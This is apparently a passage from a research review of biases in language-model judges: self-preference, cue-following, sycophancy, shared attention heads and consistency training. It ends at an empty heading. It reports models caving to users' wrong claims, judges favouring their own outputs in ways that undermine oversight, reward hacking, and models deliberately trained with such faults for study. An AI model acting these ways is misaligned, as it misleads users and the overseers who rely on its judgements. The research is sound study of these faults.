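| Mechanism | Where self-preference should be larger | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising its own text | Long answers in a distinctive style | Disguising the author's style |
| Familiar wording | Tasks with many ways to phrase an answer | Rewording the answer less predictably |
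| Reacting to an author label | Prompts that name the judge as the author | Removing the label |
| Repeating its own errors | Questions the judge gets wrong | Giving the judge the correct answer |

A popular early explanation for self-preference was that models recognise their own writing. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to become better or worse at identifying their own summaries, and found that self-preference rose with this ability. But the training could have changed something else that affects both, such as how sensitive the model is to style.

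There is some evidence that models favour their own answers because of the wording. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in an attractive style, Chen and colleagues' measure of self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The rewriting could have hidden which model wrote each answer or made the wording less familiar, and the result doesn't show which of these reduced the bias.

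### Familiar wording and related models

Researchers measure how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity. As a language model reads, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity summarises the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p)

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model, and lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Models tend to write what they find probable, so their own answers should have low perplexity for them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) argue in *Self-preference bias in LLM-as-a-judge* that judges favour predictable text in general, and therefore favour their own.

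If so, judges should also favour related models, which learn from similar data and write in similar ways. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,312 comparisons among four model families. No judge saw its own answers. The table shows each family's share of wins. When the verdict changed with the order of the answers, each side got half a win.

| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other judges |
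|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did better with its own judge than with other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 points before rounding. This compares different judges on the same family's answers, so differences in quality between families don't affect it. Comparing one judge's support for different families would have hidden the pattern, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. By that measure, the Qwen judge favours Qwen by 16 points and the Yi judge appears to have no bias.

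The advantage was 7.7 points on two sets of general requests and about half that, 3.9 points, on WildBench, a set of difficult tasks from real users.

Answers from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with 4 for other answers. A shared family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability and by 12% afterwards, a reduction of 61% in the underlying coefficient. This doesn't prove that familiar wording causes the preference, because clear writing may be both easier to predict and better, and the researchers didn't vary predictability while holding quality fixed. They also measured perplexity on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

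### Is language bias the same thing?

Judges also tend to prefer English answers, perhaps because English is more familiar to them. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested this with multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. The judges saw a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges tended to choose the English answer whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, some still preferred English and others the language of the question.

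Perplexity explained only part of this. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for several languages, the correlation between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even when two pairs of answers had the same gap in perplexity, the judge favoured English more if the alternative was in Chinese. Adding the language to a regression that already contained perplexity improved its predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and least for languages such as Chinese.

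Measurement error may exaggerate the role of language. To compare perplexities, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style. Mistakes in those rewrites would make perplexity look less important than it is, just as noisy human scores do for quality. Even so, a remedy for familiar wording might not remove language bias. Judges were also less accurate when both answers were in Swahili or Yoruba. Since there was no English answer to prefer, this was a failure to recognise the right answer.

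### Telling the judge who wrote it

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model did this 30 times. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple program could identify which model had made a given selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

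When the judges didn't know the author, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Two judges gave nearly everything the same few scores. Without those two, the average self-preference was 0.003 points after correcting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, but self-preference still varied substantially between judges. Before the corrections, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points below.

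The researchers next told the judges that a selection was either "your own" or another language model's. Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, and the effect was the same size regardless of which model had really made the selection. Six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Since the labels didn't name a model, the reputation of a particular developer can't explain the effect.

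The label also affected scores for research proposals, but less. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10. It raised scores for novelty and excitement by similar amounts but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

### Which explanation fits best?

Familiar wording can explain the widest range of results on open-ended tasks, covering judges' preference for related models, the effect of rewriting and the appeal of machine-written product descriptions. Self-recognition does not easily explain the preference for related models or the appeal of the product descriptions, because the judge needn't have written the text it favours. Author labels can't explain any of the three results, since the judges didn't know who wrote the text.

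Chae and colleagues think their blind test counts against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference, because each model's selections followed a distinctive pattern that should have seemed familiar to it. But every model chose from the same sentences, so none of the wording was its own, and the researchers didn't measure perplexity. If familiarity depends on wording, self-preference should have disappeared in that test, and on average it did.

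Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the nine models that favoured their rivals. A model's own text should nearly always be familiar to it, so familiarity predicts a preference for its own work. Some other preference must outweigh it in those nine models, perhaps for a style they don't write in themselves. Among Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 favoured its rivals on general requests, while Sonnet 4.6 favoured itself on therapy sessions. The model, the task and the format all differed, so it isn't clear which of them reversed the bias.

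On tasks with checkable answers, repeated errors explain the bias better than familiar wording does. A model that has made a mistake in a calculation may make the same one when it checks the work, and would then approve any answer that contains it, whoever wrote it. This would explain why models favour their own wrong answers most on questions they can't solve. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models that behave like them, as we would expect if similar models share errors. If a teacher had a model write proofs and then mark them, rewriting the proofs in a different style might remove the advantage of familiar wording, but the model could still miss its own mistakes.

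## Do different biases in a language model share internal parts?

Self-preference may come from different mechanisms on different tasks, and one mechanism may produce several biases. When models answer multiple-choice questions, a few components can carry the effect of several kinds of misleading cue, even if the model represents those cues differently. There is much less evidence of shared components when models write free-form answers or judge other models' work.

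### Do models that show one bias show others?

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases, including anchoring, framing and confirmation bias. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios, then varied the details to make 27,500 prompts. In one framing example, a user must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Picking the second surgeon counts as biased, because 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive.

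On average, between 17.8% and 57.3% of a model's answers were biased. Models that showed less of one bias usually showed less of the others. Calculated from the published scores, the average correlation across the 28 pairs of biases is about 0.49. But larger models did better on most biases, and the link nearly disappears among models of similar size:

| Models compared | Number of models | Average correlation between biases |
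|---|---|---|
| All models | 45 | 0.49 |
| 7 to 10 billion parameters | 10 | −0.02 |
| 24 to 72 billion parameters | 11 | 0.12 |

Some pairs of biases still correlate positively among the ten smaller models. For example, availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind) correlates at 0.88 with a tendency to read good or bad meanings into ambiguous events. Other pairs correlate negatively, and ten models are too few for any single correlation to be very reliable.

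General ability may therefore explain most of the overall link between biases in models, as numeracy explains part of the link in people. A model that can convert a mortality rate into a success rate will avoid the surgeon error, regardless of what causes it in weaker models.

A model's answering habits can also create correlations between tests. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined personality questionnaires in which some items describe a trait and others its opposite. A talkative person should agree with "I talk a lot" and disagree with "I am quiet". People's answers mostly followed this pattern, but the differences between 56 models came mainly from a tendency to answer in one direction whatever the item described. Two bias tests with the same format could correlate across models for a similar reason.

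### A direction for each cue

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, published in July, looked inside models to study seven kinds of cue. A cue is text in the prompt that points to an answer without giving evidence for it. These four matter most here:

- *Suggested answer*: the user says something like "I think the answer is C".
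- *Fake earlier answer*: the conversation shows the model having already chosen C.
- *Irrelevant fact*: a true statement draws attention to C but has no bearing on the question.
- *Wrong examples*: the prompt contains example questions with wrong answers.

The team studied five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found a direction for each cue in four steps:

1. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without the cue, and asked for a single letter with no reasoning.
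2. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. If the cue made it switch to the wrong option, they counted a flip. If it stayed with the right answer, it had resisted.
3. They recorded the activations at the end of each cued prompt, just before the model answered.
4. They subtracted the average activations for resisted cues from the average for flips.

Balancing the answer letters hardly changed the results, even though a direction could have represented "answer C" instead of "follow the cue".

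Gupta and colleagues tested the directions on new subject matter by computing each one from three question sets and using it to predict flips on a fourth. The average AUC ranged from 0.69 in Mistral to 0.82 in Qwen, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When they subtracted the direction while the model ran, 7% to 20% of flips returned to the correct answer, compared with less than 5% for a random direction. The directions therefore affect the answers, but most flips remained when steering was weak enough to preserve at least 90% of the answers that were already correct.

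The team then compared the directions for different cues by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine near 0. In Qwen, four cues had similar directions: the suggested answer, the irrelevant fact, wrong examples, and examples with a misleading pattern. The table shows the average cosine between those four and the average for other pairs.

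| Model | Among the four cues | Other pairs of cues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| OLMo | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Mistral | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Qwen's result is partly due to the team choosing the four cues for their similarity in Qwen. But another test supports the difference between models. A direction for one of the four cues predicted flips caused by another with an average AUC of 0.79 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, which is barely better than guessing.

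Two cues that look alike to a person can also have different directions. A suggested answer and a fake earlier answer both anchor the model to a particular option, but the cosine between their directions ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma. In most of the models, their directions were no more similar than those of an average pair of cues.

These comparisons suggest that the cues share little in Llama, but when used for steering, directions with almost no geometric overlap could partly replace one another. With stronger steering than before, a cue's own direction reversed 29.2% of Llama's flips, directions from other cues reversed 21.9%, and random directions reversed 0.8%.

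### The same attention heads for several cues

In October, Gupta, Zhang and Jin looked for shared components instead of shared directions (*Many Biases, One Circuit*, 2026). They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the activations at the current token.

They patched one head at a time, replacing its output with the one it produced for the same question without the cue, and ranked the heads by how many flips each patch reversed. They then patched the top eight together on further flips caused by four cues: the suggested answer, the fake earlier answer, the irrelevant fact and the wrong example.

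| Model | Flips reversed by eight heads |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% |

In the first three models, random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of flips. The Llama result is slightly inflated because the team had also used a fifth of its test flips to choose the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, sixteen heads reversed only 58% of flips, so the effect was spread more widely. In a fifth model, Gemma-2-2B, seven heads reversed 80% of flips, but this test used only suggested answers.

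To check whether the four cues share heads or each depend on their own two of the eight, Gupta and colleagues chose the heads using three cues and tested them on the fourth. The heads reversed 81% to 98% of flips from the unseen cue in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B. This is strong evidence that several cues depend on the same heads when these models answer multiple-choice questions.

A final stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, also made cues more influential in 19 of 20 combinations of model and cue. In two models, the team then swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. An attention pattern records how much each head draws on each earlier token. For suggested answers, the swap moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. For two other cues, it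 moved the versions 48% to 78% of the way in the three cases where training had made a measurable difference.

### Where the shared heads come from

In their July study, Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the susceptibility to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Four of the five base models hardly ever changed their answers. However, the October experiments showed that the chat format can make this comparison misleading, because many base models rarely answer correctly in that format, leaving few correct answers for a cue to change. With plain text, base models often followed cues, and assistant training made four of six models less susceptible. Gemma-2-9B changed its answer on 71% of questions before this training and 25% afterwards.

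The October study also copied some of the base model's weights for the important heads into the assistant model. This barely changed how often the assistant model followed cues, so those weights don't explain why the two models differ. In chat format, training the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading cue, was enough to make it follow cues about as often as a fully trained assistant. Gupta and colleagues conclude that assistant training activates heads that already exist.

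### Why the heads matter less in free-form answers

The same heads had only a modest role when models answered open trivia questions in their own words after the user stated a wrong belief about the answer. Patching the heads reversed 16% of flips in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1% to 7% for random heads. In Llama, it reversed 7%, compared with up to 5% for random heads.

Part of what the cues share may therefore be the process of choosing a letter. Patching replaces a head's output with its output from a run that ended with the right answer. If a head normally carries the chosen letter to the output, patching it could reverse a flip whatever caused it. The cues would still share that head, but the overlap would depend on the response format and might disappear when the model answers in a sentence.

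The heads have some influence beyond single questions with lettered answers. When a user challenged a correct answer in a second turn, patching heads chosen in advance reversed 75% of retractions in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama, which fell short of the 50% threshold the team had set for success.

The models seem to use similar processing for good and bad suggestions. When Gupta and colleagues greatly reduced Gemma-2-2B's attention to a suggested answer, they removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions added and 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions added. A remedy that weakens this processing could therefore make a model less biased but also less able to use good advice.

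### How both results can be true

The two studies used the same benchmark and many of the same models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Their results are compatible because directions and patching measure different things. A direction includes everything that differs on average between cases where a cue flipped the model's answer and cases where the model resisted it, whether or not the difference affects the answer. Patching measures only how much a component affects the answer.

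Suppose an attention head responds to the sum of two numbers in the activations. A suggested answer adds (2, 0), and a fake earlier answer adds (0, 2). These two directions are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0, but each cue raises the sum by 2. Patching the head would remove the effect of both cues.

The example also shows how steering can work across cues. Subtracting the suggested-answer direction, (2, 0), from a prompt with a fake earlier answer changes the cue's contribution from (0, 2) to (−2, 2), which adds up to zero, so the head no longer responds. This would explain why different cues share heads in Llama, and why steering works across them, even though their directions overlap little.

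This is still a hypothesis about the real models. To test it, researchers could add each cue's direction separately and measure how much the output of the shared heads changes. If the output changes for every direction, the cues act through the same heads. If it changes for only some, part of the agreement in the patching results must have another cause.

### Agreeing about facts and opinions

Two forms of the same behaviour can also be closely related in one model and largely separate in another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth or of its own position.

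Each conversation began with a false claim or a strong opinion from the user. The assistant corrected the claim or disagreed with the opinion, and the user replied with something like "That's not correct". The researchers checked whether the model then gave in. They trained a simple detector on the activations from one kind of conversation and tested it on both kinds.

In Gemma-3-12B, the detectors transferred well. A detector trained on facts had an AUC of 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 0.91 and 0.61. Detectors trained on opinions differed similarly between the two models.

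The researchers found the same difference when they steered the models. The next table gives the largest change, in percentage points, in how often each model gave in when steered with directions from each kind of conversation.

| Model and behaviour | Direction from the same kind | Direction from the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, facts | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma, opinions | 80 | 82 |
| Llama, facts | 22 | 11 |
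| Llama, opinions | 59 | 19 |

The directions for facts and opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, using separate directions reduced sycophancy more than using one combined direction. The lowest rate for opinions was 14% with the combined direction and 7% with separate ones.

Similar wording could explain some of the transfer between detectors. Baez and colleagues recorded the activations after the model had responded, when it might already have written "You're right". A classifier that used only the words had an AUC of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions in Gemma, nearly as good as the detectors that used activations. The steering results are better evidence that the two forms share something in Gemma, because they show an effect on later behaviour.

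### When any disturbance lowers a bias score

Successful steering across biases doesn't prove that the biases share a mechanism. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested four groups of biases in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B:

- errors of judgement such as anchoring
- order effects when comparing two answers
- social stereotypes
- a preference for the first option in opinion surveys

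They found the directions by comparing prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with prompts that warned against it. For survey questions, one prompt said that items listed first "may deserve closer consideration", while the other said that order did not indicate quality. A simple detector distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an average accuracy of 97.8%, but it could have been detecting the advice in the prompt rather than a bias in the model's answers.

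The steering results are weak evidence that the four groups of biases have much in common, because random directions worked about as well as learned ones. Steering with a direction from the same group lowered the share of biased answers by 14 percentage points on average, and steering with one from another group lowered it by 13. But across the eight combinations of model and group, the learned directions lowered bias scores by an average of 12.0 points and the random ones by 11.3. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and the random directions did better in three.

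One likely reason is that damaging a model can stop it from giving the biased answer. In early tests, strong steering reduced the bias score to zero in every group. But much weaker steering had already cut accuracy on ten very easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, from 100% to about 7%. A bias score of zero is not evidence that the bias has been removed if the model can no longer answer the question.

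Huang and colleagues still think the learned directions capture something meaningful, because these were slightly more effective overall. They could be right, but the difference wasn't significant, so there is little reason to treat the transfer between groups as evidence of a common mechanism.

The transfer in Gupta and colleagues' July study is harder to explain as general damage to the model. The model had to return to the correct answer, which general damage would rarely achieve, and random directions had little effect. Baez and colleagues report no test with random directions, but they could make Gemma more or less sycophantic by changing the strength and sign of the steering, and the effect was nearly linear. General damage would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

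Even if steering has a specific effect, that doesn't prove the biases share a component, because steering can hide a bias without removing its cause. Patching the same attention heads for several biases gives more direct evidence, because it shows that those heads carry the effect of each bias.

### What this means for model judges

Gupta and colleagues left position bias in judging out of their July study because the benchmark tests it by asking a model to compare two answers, which didn't fit their multiple-choice method. The study therefore can't show whether position bias shares a direction with the other biases. Huang and colleagues did include paired answers, and found that when the answers were swapped, Llama picked the same position 56% of the time and Qwen 66%. But steering with random directions worked about as well as steering with learned ones, so their steering results don't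 show what causes the preference for a position.

The shared heads are most likely to matter when the prompt indicates which answer a judge should choose. A note that most reviewers preferred answer A closely resembles a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. Length bias and self-preference are different because they can occur without the prompt naming a winner. Single-answer scoring has no options to name. Xu and colleagues' steering test suggests that some biases partly overlap in that format too, but it doesn't identify the components they share.

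Low confidence may help to predict which verdicts will change, since close calls are the easiest to reverse, but it may not be a more general mechanism that causes the changes. Gupta and colleagues' October study found that models were more likely to follow a cue when they had been less confident without it. But when the researchers used steering to change a model's confidence, this had no consistent effect on how often it followed cues.

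Most of these experiments also required an immediate answer, whereas many judges reason before giving a verdict. In Tulu-3-8B, reasoning first reduced the rate of following wrong suggestions from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on factual questions. The model could work out the arithmetic but couldn't derive a fact it was unsure of. A judge might similarly resist a misleading note about a short calculation but follow a similar one about an essay.

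The school from the earlier example could use these results to decide what to test first. If a note recommending one essay sways its judge, a note recommending one of two proofs may well sway it too, especially if the judge has to answer with a letter. The same finding gives the mathematics teacher little reason to expect the judge to favour longer proofs.

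## Does training away one bias weaken others?

Training against one bias can weaken others, though usually much less than the one it targets, and it can make some worse. Researchers can use such training to test whether two biases share a cause. If one process produces both and training repairs that process, both should shrink.

If training a model against one bias also weakens another, that is only weak evidence that the two share a cause, because the model may have learned something broader, such as to distrust anything unusual in a prompt. If only the first bias weakens, the two may still share a cause, because the model may have learned only to spot that bias's trigger.

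### Teaching people a statistical rule

People often draw confident conclusions from very few cases. They would do this less if they applied the law of large numbers, which says that a large random sample is usually a better guide than a small one. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested whether teaching people this rule helps them reason about subjects not covered in the training.

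In their first experiment, 347 adults and high school students wrote answers to 15 everyday problems where the rule was relevant. Five problems involved obvious chance, such as slot machines, five involved objective records, such as car repairs, and five involved personal impressions, such as whether a student would like a college. Before the test, some people read about the rule and watched the experimenter draw coloured gumballs from an urn. Some read three worked examples, all about objective records, and some did both. The rest had no training or read only a one-sentence statement of the rule with a brief example.

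| Training | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those that used it well | Good statistical answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One sentence | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule and gumballs | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Both | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The single sentence made almost no difference, so a hint about what the experimenters wanted could not fully explain the gains from training. People who had read only the worked examples improved about as much on problems about chance and personal impressions as on those about objective records, so they had learned a rule they could use on topics other than cars or sport.

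The subject still affected how often people used statistical reasoning. Across all the groups, they used it in 75% of answers about obvious chance but only 33% of answers about personal impressions. When they did use it, they used it about equally well in every subject, so the main difficulty was noticing that the rule applied.

In 1991, Fong and Nisbett trained people on problems about either sport or ability tests, then tested them on both subjects. Right after the training, people did as well in the subject they hadn't studied as in the one they had. Two weeks later they did worse in the unstudied subject, but still better than people without training.

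Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, objected that most of the college students still didn't apply the training to the example problems. In the first experiment, too, even the best-trained group gave good statistical answers less than half the time. Training can therefore help equally across subjects and still leave most of the errors uncorrected.

Longer training can improve reasoning outside the field being taught. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine, where students learn to deal with variable evidence, greatly improved statistical reasoning about everyday events, but training in chemistry did not.

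These results fit the idea that some errors occur together because people lack the same piece of knowledge. But the experiments on the law of large numbers mostly tested one rule on different topics. They give no reason to expect that learning to distrust small samples also reduces anchoring.

### Games, videos and an unannounced case

In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported two experiments in which people learned about three biases by playing a computer game or watching a video. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the belief that one is less biased than other people, and the habit of explaining others' behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does.

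Immediately after training, the games reduced bias by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the games and 19% for the videos. People also improved on kinds of problem the training had not used. But each test covered the same three biases as the training, so the experiments can't show whether teaching people about anchoring alone would reduce their confirmation bias.

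People might also behave differently when nobody reminds them of the training. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this with 290 graduate students who took training on confirmation bias as part of their courses. The students also worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without knowing that it was connected to the training. Their timetables determined whether they solved the case before or after the training. Those who solved it afterwards were 29% less likely to choose the option that fitted the initial hypothesis, which was the worse one.

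This is good evidence that a fix for one bias can carry over to a realistic task. It is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, because the order of training depended on people's timetables, and it rests on a single case.

Truong (2022) tried another way to rule out that people were just giving the answers an experimenter wanted. He used Venn diagrams, overlapping circles that show how groups relate, to teach people to avoid the conjunction fallacy. The training helped them on new problems even when he disguised its purpose.

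In a 2021 review, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet found only 12 studies that had adequately tested whether the effects of training to reduce bias last or transfer. All 12 tested people at least two weeks later, but only one tested transfer to different tasks and contexts. The reviewers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that the training would substantially improve decisions in real life, more because there were few tests than because the training had failed in them. Studies that train people on one bias and measure a quite different one are even rarer.

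### Training a model to ignore a cue

Researchers can run that missing experiment on a language model. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken, to resist one cue and tested it on eight other biases. The cue was a user's suggestion that a particular answer was right. The training had three steps:

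1. They asked the model a multiple-choice question without the cue and saved its reasoning and answer.
2. They added a suggestion in favour of an option chosen at random, which was sometimes the correct one.
3. They trained the model to give its saved response to the prompt with the suggestion.

The method doesn't require correct answers, because it only teaches the model to respond as it would have without the cue. Chua and colleagues also trained a control model on its own responses to prompts without cues, to measure how much of any improvement comes from extra training alone.

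For most biases, the measure was how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For position bias, it was how often the model's verdict on two pieces of text changed when the texts swapped places. For the challenge "Are you sure?", it was how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

| Bias | Before training | Control | After training on suggested answers |
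|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Wrong example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Black square next to an option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Examples that reward hindsight | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Fake earlier answer | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Position bias in judging | 51% | 48% | 49% |

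Training reduced the bias towards suggested answers by 86%, even on new question sets. The other eight biases fell by 37% on average. They also fell by 12% in the control model, whose training involved no cue, so about a third of the apparent transfer came from training without a cue.

The apparent similarity between two cues was a poor predictor of how well the fix transferred. Wrong examples and fake earlier answers both state that a particular option is correct, and in some other models they act through the same attention heads. But the effect of wrong examples fell by 71%, while the effect of fake earlier answers fell by 26%.

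Position bias hardly changed, and the control did just as well. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no misleading text for the model to ignore. Noise may also have contributed. The rate before training was 51%, close to what random verdicts would give, and learning to ignore cues wouldn't make random verdicts agree.

The other biases fell by an average of 37% when the team trained the model on many paraphrases of the suggestion, but by 20% when they used only one wording. A model that sees one wording may learn to ignore that wording more than suggestions in general.

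Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that the original method makes models memorise such surface features. In their version, the model keeps writing new responses to prompts with the cue throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model, given the same prompt without the cue, calculates the probability of each token in the response. The model learns to write tokens to which the copy assigns a high probability.

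Across three models, this reduced how often they adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the original method. The test used new questions but kept the same format and kind of cue, so it shows an improvement on one bias but doesn't show whether other biases would also weaken.

### Four methods compared

The October 2026 study *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, by Gupta, Zhang and Jin, compared four versions of this training on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four used the same 1,213 questions, with a suggested answer at the start of each prompt. They differ in what they try to keep the same when the cue is present:

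- *Answers*: the words that the model writes, as in Chua and colleagues' method.
- *Activations*: the activations at every layer, a method from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.
- *Attention*: the heads' attention patterns over the question.
- *Rates*: how often the model picks the suggested letter over many attempts.

The next table shows how often a wrong cue made a model abandon an answer that it got right without the cue.

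| Training | Gemma, suggested answer | Gemma, five other cues | Llama, suggested answer | Llama, five other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| Answers | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| Activations | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| Attention | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| Rates | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

Every method weakened the trained cue more than the others. Matching rates seems to transfer best, but part of its success with Gemma is misleading, because the trained model answered D to 54% of questions without a cue. A model that often answers D will fail to follow most cues for A, B or C, whatever it has learned about cues. After a correction for this tendency, matching rates did about as well as matching answers on the five other cues in Gemma. In Llama, matching rates kept a clear lead.

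Llama's average after training on answers hides two opposite changes. The model followed fake earlier answers less often (58%, down from 75%), but arguments for a wrong option misled it much more often (74%, up from 51%). These arguments also misled Gemma more often (82%, up from 74%). Training against one cue had therefore strengthened the effect of another.

How well the fix worked also depended on where the cue appeared. When suggested answers came at the start of the test prompt, as in training, all four methods removed at least 80% of their effect. When they came after the answer options, matching activations or attention removed only 14% to 28%. Gupta and colleagues then repeated the training on answers with cues in four different places. The fix now also worked for cues at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it became half as strong for cues at the start.

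After training, most of the remaining errors still passed through the attention heads that several cues share. For the methods that match activations or attention, most of the change was in earlier layers. The training may have made it harder for a familiar cue in a familiar place to reach the shared heads, while other cues could still reach them. This may help to explain why fixes transfer poorly even between cues that share parts of a model. Weak transfer is therefore poor evidence that two biases have separate causes.

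### Correct cues lose influence too

A user's suggestion is sometimes right, so an ideal fix would make a model ignore wrong suggestions and still use correct ones. Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that the models got wrong without help, suggesting either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount. Across the four methods, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

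The training does little to teach the model to distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones. About 80% of the suggestions in it were wrong, and even when a suggestion was right, the target was the model's own earlier answer, which was often wrong. The team tried to fix this by using the correct answers to choose better targets, but both correct and wrong suggestions then kept more of their influence.

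Another type of training may work better. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which the cue was right half the time and models earned a reward for correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. Those models still performed well when the cue was right.

### When consistency makes a fault worse

Consistency training uses the model's own answers as its targets, so it can reinforce faults already in those answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on 108 models that had learned specific faults. To produce sycophancy, for example, they trained models on conversations in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model agreed. The trained models also agreed with users who gave wrong answers.

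Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but it usually made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of training runs reduced sycophancy.

Some of the methods generate several answers and train the model on the one with the highest score, such as the one it is most confident in. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than honest ones. If the model generates three answers, the highest-scoring one will be honest only if all three are, which happens 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, so 93.6% of the training targets will be sycophantic. If honest answers always scored higher, only 0.6³ = 21.6% of the targets would be sycophantic.

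Africa and Mani found that this kind of selection contributed to the rise in sycophancy, but that training on the model's own output, even without selection, explained much of the fall in other faults. Their models had been deliberately trained to be sycophantic, so an ordinary assistant might respond differently. Irpan and colleagues found that two of the same seven methods reduced sycophancy in ordinary models. A method that weakens one fault may not weaken others, or even the same fault in every model.

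### Judges trained against twelve biases

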